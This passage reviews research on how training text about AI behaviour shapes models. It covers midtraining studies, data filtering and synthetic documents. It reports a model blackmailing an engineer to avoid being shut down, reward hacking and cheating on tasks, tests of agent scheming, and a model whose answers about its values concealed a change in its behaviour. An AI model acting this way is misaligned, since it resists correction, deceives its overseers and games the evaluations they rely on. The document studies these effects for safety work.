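In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat the result under more realistic conditions. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well. They trained another copy on 230,000 about AIs behaving badly. Each set had about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and factual questions. None had safety training, because it could have hidden the effect.

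| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tice and colleagues' questions | The expected order, but with smaller gaps and far fewer bad choices |
| Seven tests in conversation | Similar scores for good and bad documents on five, with one exception in each direction |
| Tests of scheming and cheating by agents | No significant difference on average |

In one of the two exceptions, the copy with good documents was less likely to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. In the other, the copy with bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On all seven conversation tests, both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the issue more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently later.

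This weakens the case for adding Tice and colleagues' documents in midtraining. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because OpenAI didn't remove anything and had already pretrained all three copies on whatever text about AI it normally uses. The researchers also point out that 340 million tokens might be too few, and that the effects of documents added earlier might last longer.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

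Anthropic reached a more positive conclusion two months later. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers blaming this on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Kutasov and colleagues point out that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with very little tool use, so it didn't cover situations in which an AI acts on its own inside a company. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs from its pretraining text. Reinforcement learning improved the model's behaviour. They argue that more of this later training should have made the behaviour worse if the training had caused the blackmail.

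They then added documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave, along with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that documents can change what a model does in an unfamiliar situation, but weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from. The researchers added good stories without removing any bad ones, and the good stories could have helped even if bad ones didn't cause the blackmail. Anthropic also has some interest in blaming other people's writing, although Kutasov and colleagues put much of the blame on gaps in the company's own training.

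Anthropic's result may differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic's documents described one named model in detail, and Anthropic then trained that model to act as the character described. OpenAI used stories about various AIs, followed by training on mathematics and code, which did not specifically link the model to any of them.

### Does later training win?

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, so it is defending its own work. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. A single essay is also a tiny part of a corpus that already includes thousands of stories about good and bad AIs.

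Its main example is a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They trained one copy of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often does this, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more, but almost every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. AI Futures Project adds that the documents came in a separate stage near the end of training, where they have much more influence than they would in the middle of a crawl.

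Baines, Bostock and colleagues provide stronger support for this view in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, so that no earlier text could affect the result. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens of documents. Some documents describe dispatchers who follow a charter meant to share work fairly, and others describe dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

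In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments in which fairness and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers still described the charter correctly and expressed a preference for following rules over making money, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

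A few bad examples in post-training can apparently undo the effect of a great deal of good text from earlier training, and a few good ones might also undo the effect of bad text. A developer with limited time should probably check the example conversations first. Those collections are also far smaller than a web crawl, so people can read a reasonable share of them.

But later training can override earlier text only in the situations it covers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training made a model behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly when working as an agent. The same researchers had found that learning to cheat on tasks could make a model misbehave more widely. They prevented this with documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. What a model has read about the meaning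 of an act can therefore affect what it learns from doing it.

### Early or late

Experiments have given conflicting results about when text about values matters most. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects on what it has just read in the light of a written set of values. The comments made up about half a percent of the text.

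Models that saw the comments from the start of training made safer choices in moral dilemmas about AI, but models that saw them only at the end did not. The gap was about 4 points in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger one. Seeing the comments only at the end was enough to make models better at resisting users who try to trick them into helping with something harmful.

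This study and that of Tice and colleagues agree better on the finished assistants than on the base models. Before post-training, late documents had the largest effects in Tice and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict the finding here. After post-training, on the article questions with the "AI assistant" instruction, their models made bad choices 12% of the time when good examples appeared throughout training, 14% when they came in the extra stage, and 20% when they came only in midtraining.

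Minder and colleagues also trained a model that learned nothing from harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. This did not improve its choices in the AI dilemmas. Their filter targeted harmful content in general rather than text about AI, so it did not repeat Tice and colleagues' filter, and neither did the other later studies. The drop from 45% to 31% is still the only direct measurement of what happens when a developer takes text about AI out of pretraining.

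### Text about the people who use AI

Articles about AI often describe its users, and those descriptions may also affect models. For *Social Priors* (2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson wrote four versions of the same articles, reports, forum threads and podcast transcripts. The versions describe the same tasks but give users different motives. In one version, users mostly want to help others. In another, they want to exploit people. For example, a researcher who uses an assistant to review a field leaves out contrary evidence to mislead funders. In the third, users have ordinary ambitions, and in the fourth they just want to get the work done.

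Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model that was already post-trained, on about 12,000 documents from each version. When given ordinary, harmless requests, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of them, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a game where a player can send up to $10 to a partner who may return some of it, that copy sent an average of 8 cents to a person with a record of cheating and $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

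What models said about users changed even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text. Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs produced a different pattern of changes, so distrust of users isn't just a side effect of training on text about bad AIs. But as in several of the other experiments, the documents came at the end of training and were all slanted the same way.

A content farm that publishes many stories about students cheating and criminals writing scams could shift a model's expectations in this way. A filter designed to remove stories about evil machines would keep most of them. Kumar and colleagues also name AI companies' reports on how people misuse their products as a source that quality filters are unlikely to remove.

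Text about how people should treat AIs raises a related worry. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, has argued that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control (TechSpot, December 2026).

### Would an ignorant model be safer?

The main objection to removing text about misbehaving AIs is that a model may need it to learn why some actions are harmful. Tice and colleagues note that their filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it probably hadn't learned why an action like copying itself would be a problem. By contrast, many of their examples of AIs behaving well show an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting, and decides against it.

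Several results fit this objection. Training on good examples worked much better than filtering, and the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining did better after post-training than the filtered one. Both of the OpenAI copies trained on a set of documents did at least as well in conversation as the copy trained on neither set. In Maini and colleagues' work on harmful web pages, deletion alone made the finished model easier to misuse.

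Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in post-training. Training a model on examples of an AI refusing to do something unethical reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included discussion of the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%. A model seems to learn more from an explanation of why an act is wrong than from examples of an AI refusing to do it, and it's hard to write such an explanation without describing the act.

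Some evidence also supports O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works poorly against general tendencies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from several studies that removing a whole field of science from training data can give lasting protection, while removing examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, does not. A willingness to deceive people seems more like a tendency than a field of science, so filtering may work poorly against it too.

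The objection is stronger for some text about AI than for other text. An article that explains how a system cheated on a test, and how its developers found out, could help a model recognise the problem. A video that repeats the common claim that chatbots are secretly plotting teaches a model to expect such behaviour without explaining it. On this reasoning, a developer would lose little by removing the video but might lose something by removing the article, and the only published filter for AI text removes both.
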